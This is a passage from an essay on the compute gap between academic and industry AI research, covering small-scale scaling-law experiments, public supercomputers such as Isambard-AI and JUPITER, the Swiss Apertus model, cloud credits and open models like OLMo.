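Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied a more recent sample of about 9,000 papers with published code. Academics and company researchers still differed considerably in how they wrote papers and maintained code. When they worked together, their questions and habits moved towards industry's, and their papers and code were more successful. Academics who want to be read therefore have a reason to work with companies, even without pressure to do so.

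Some of the best scrutiny of scaling research has been cheap. Researchers corrected DeepMind's formula, questioned emergent abilities and explained why OpenAI's advice on model size was wrong, all without training a large model. But they relied on something a company had published or sold access to, so greater secrecy threatens this kind of work more directly than a shortage of chips does.

### How much small experiments can establish

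In 2026 researchers were still arguing over how much they could learn about large models from small ones. Several studies had found that scaling laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters were unreliable. If so, even a study of how to train models would require a sizeable budget.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame poor tuning. Training depends on settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and researchers usually try only a few combinations. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, fitted a scaling law to the best results at each size, and tested it on models with up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they found no usable law. With 64 they found an imprecise one, and with 256 they found an accurate one.

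Small models need extensive tuning because few combinations of settings work well for them. In a random search, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. The smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU, so trying 256 combinations takes less than 11 days, which many university groups could afford.

The team then used the method to decide where in a Transformer to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers flowing through the network within a reasonable range. The small experiments indicated that normalising before each main operation works better as models grow, a conclusion that developers had already taken years to reach. The method would be more convincing if it settled a question whose answer nobody knew yet.

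Lourie and colleagues recommend using small models to find out which design is better and why, not to forecast an exact loss, because small errors grow when a scaling law is extended a long way. They don't claim that a laptop can replace a data centre. They also kept the training data fixed, and expect research on data to need other techniques. Lourie and Cho's earlier work on downstream tasks showed that an accurate scaling law for loss leaves many questions about a model's abilities unanswered.

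An experiment at one small scale would have underestimated the Transformer's advantage, which grew with compute, and no small run can reveal the crashes and memory limits of a very large one. A university can still reasonably study how training works, test a new design and check a published analysis, but researchers have to test a frontier model directly to learn whether it can help somebody build a weapon.

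### Public computing and its limits

Governments have tried to narrow the divide by paying for computers. In 2023, a US government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Anthropic now spends that much on computing in less than four weeks. A NAIRR pilot began in January 2024, with computing time from federal agencies and contributions from companies.

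Europe has larger single machines. Britain's Isambard-AI opened in Bristol in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000. Each GH200 calculates about as fast as an H100. The table shows how long each machine would need for three training runs if it did nothing else and reached 40% of its peak speed. It also includes OpenAI's total for scale, though no company would put all of its chips on one run.

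| Computer | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | Llama 3 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) | A run of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| University server with 8 H100s | 33 years | 380 years | 1,000 years |
| Isambard-AI | 18 days | 7 months | 18 months |
| JUPITER | 4 days | 7 weeks | 4 months |
| OpenAI's computing power, end of 2025 | 1.4 hours | 16 hours | 41 hours |

By this count, a public supercomputer could do a final run close to the size of those behind today's best models. The main obstacle is the computing needed for the rest of the research, rather than the money for that one run. If final runs make up a tenth to a quarter of the research computing, as they did at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, developing a model with a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy the whole of JUPITER for one and a half to three and a half years. The model would be well out of date by the time it was finished, and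 JUPITER also has to serve climate scientists, physicists and many others.

In September 2025, a public project by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3. The team published the training code and documented the data, which included text in more than a thousand languages. Apertus was far weaker than V3 despite using more compute, probably because of DeepSeek's experience, its reinforcement learning and its larger network. A government cannot supply any of these just by granting computer time.

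Public capacity will also have to grow quickly just to keep its present share. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center* reports an Epoch AI study of 500 AI supercomputers, which found that companies owned most of them and that the leading machines doubled in performance every nine months. The British government plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, it would grow twentyfold in a little over two years.

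Free credits are quicker to arrange but smaller. Microsoft promised the NAIRR pilot $20 million in credits for its cloud service. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, that would pay for three or four training runs like DeepSeek-V3's final one, but the pilot divides its resources among many projects. Credits suit a researcher who needs a few hundred GPU-hours for an experiment. However, the company can end the programme, and a university that uses a company's credits to study its models is not in a strong position to criticise it.

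Open-weight models help far more people, but researchers can't tell from the weights alone what was in the training data or how the model changed as it learned. To study those, they need projects like Pythia, which published copies of its models saved throughout training, and OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. One recent version, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with about a ninetieth of the parameters.

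Public money would probably do more good in projects of this kind than in trying to match the largest companies. Besiroglu and colleagues similarly want governments to favour work that companies neglect, such as interpreting large models, making them safer and building models for unprofitable uses. A machine like Isambard-AI is large enough for a great deal of such research, including building open models with every stage of training documented. Companies are unlikely to build such open models. Only four of the 95 notable models of 2025 came with open-source training code.
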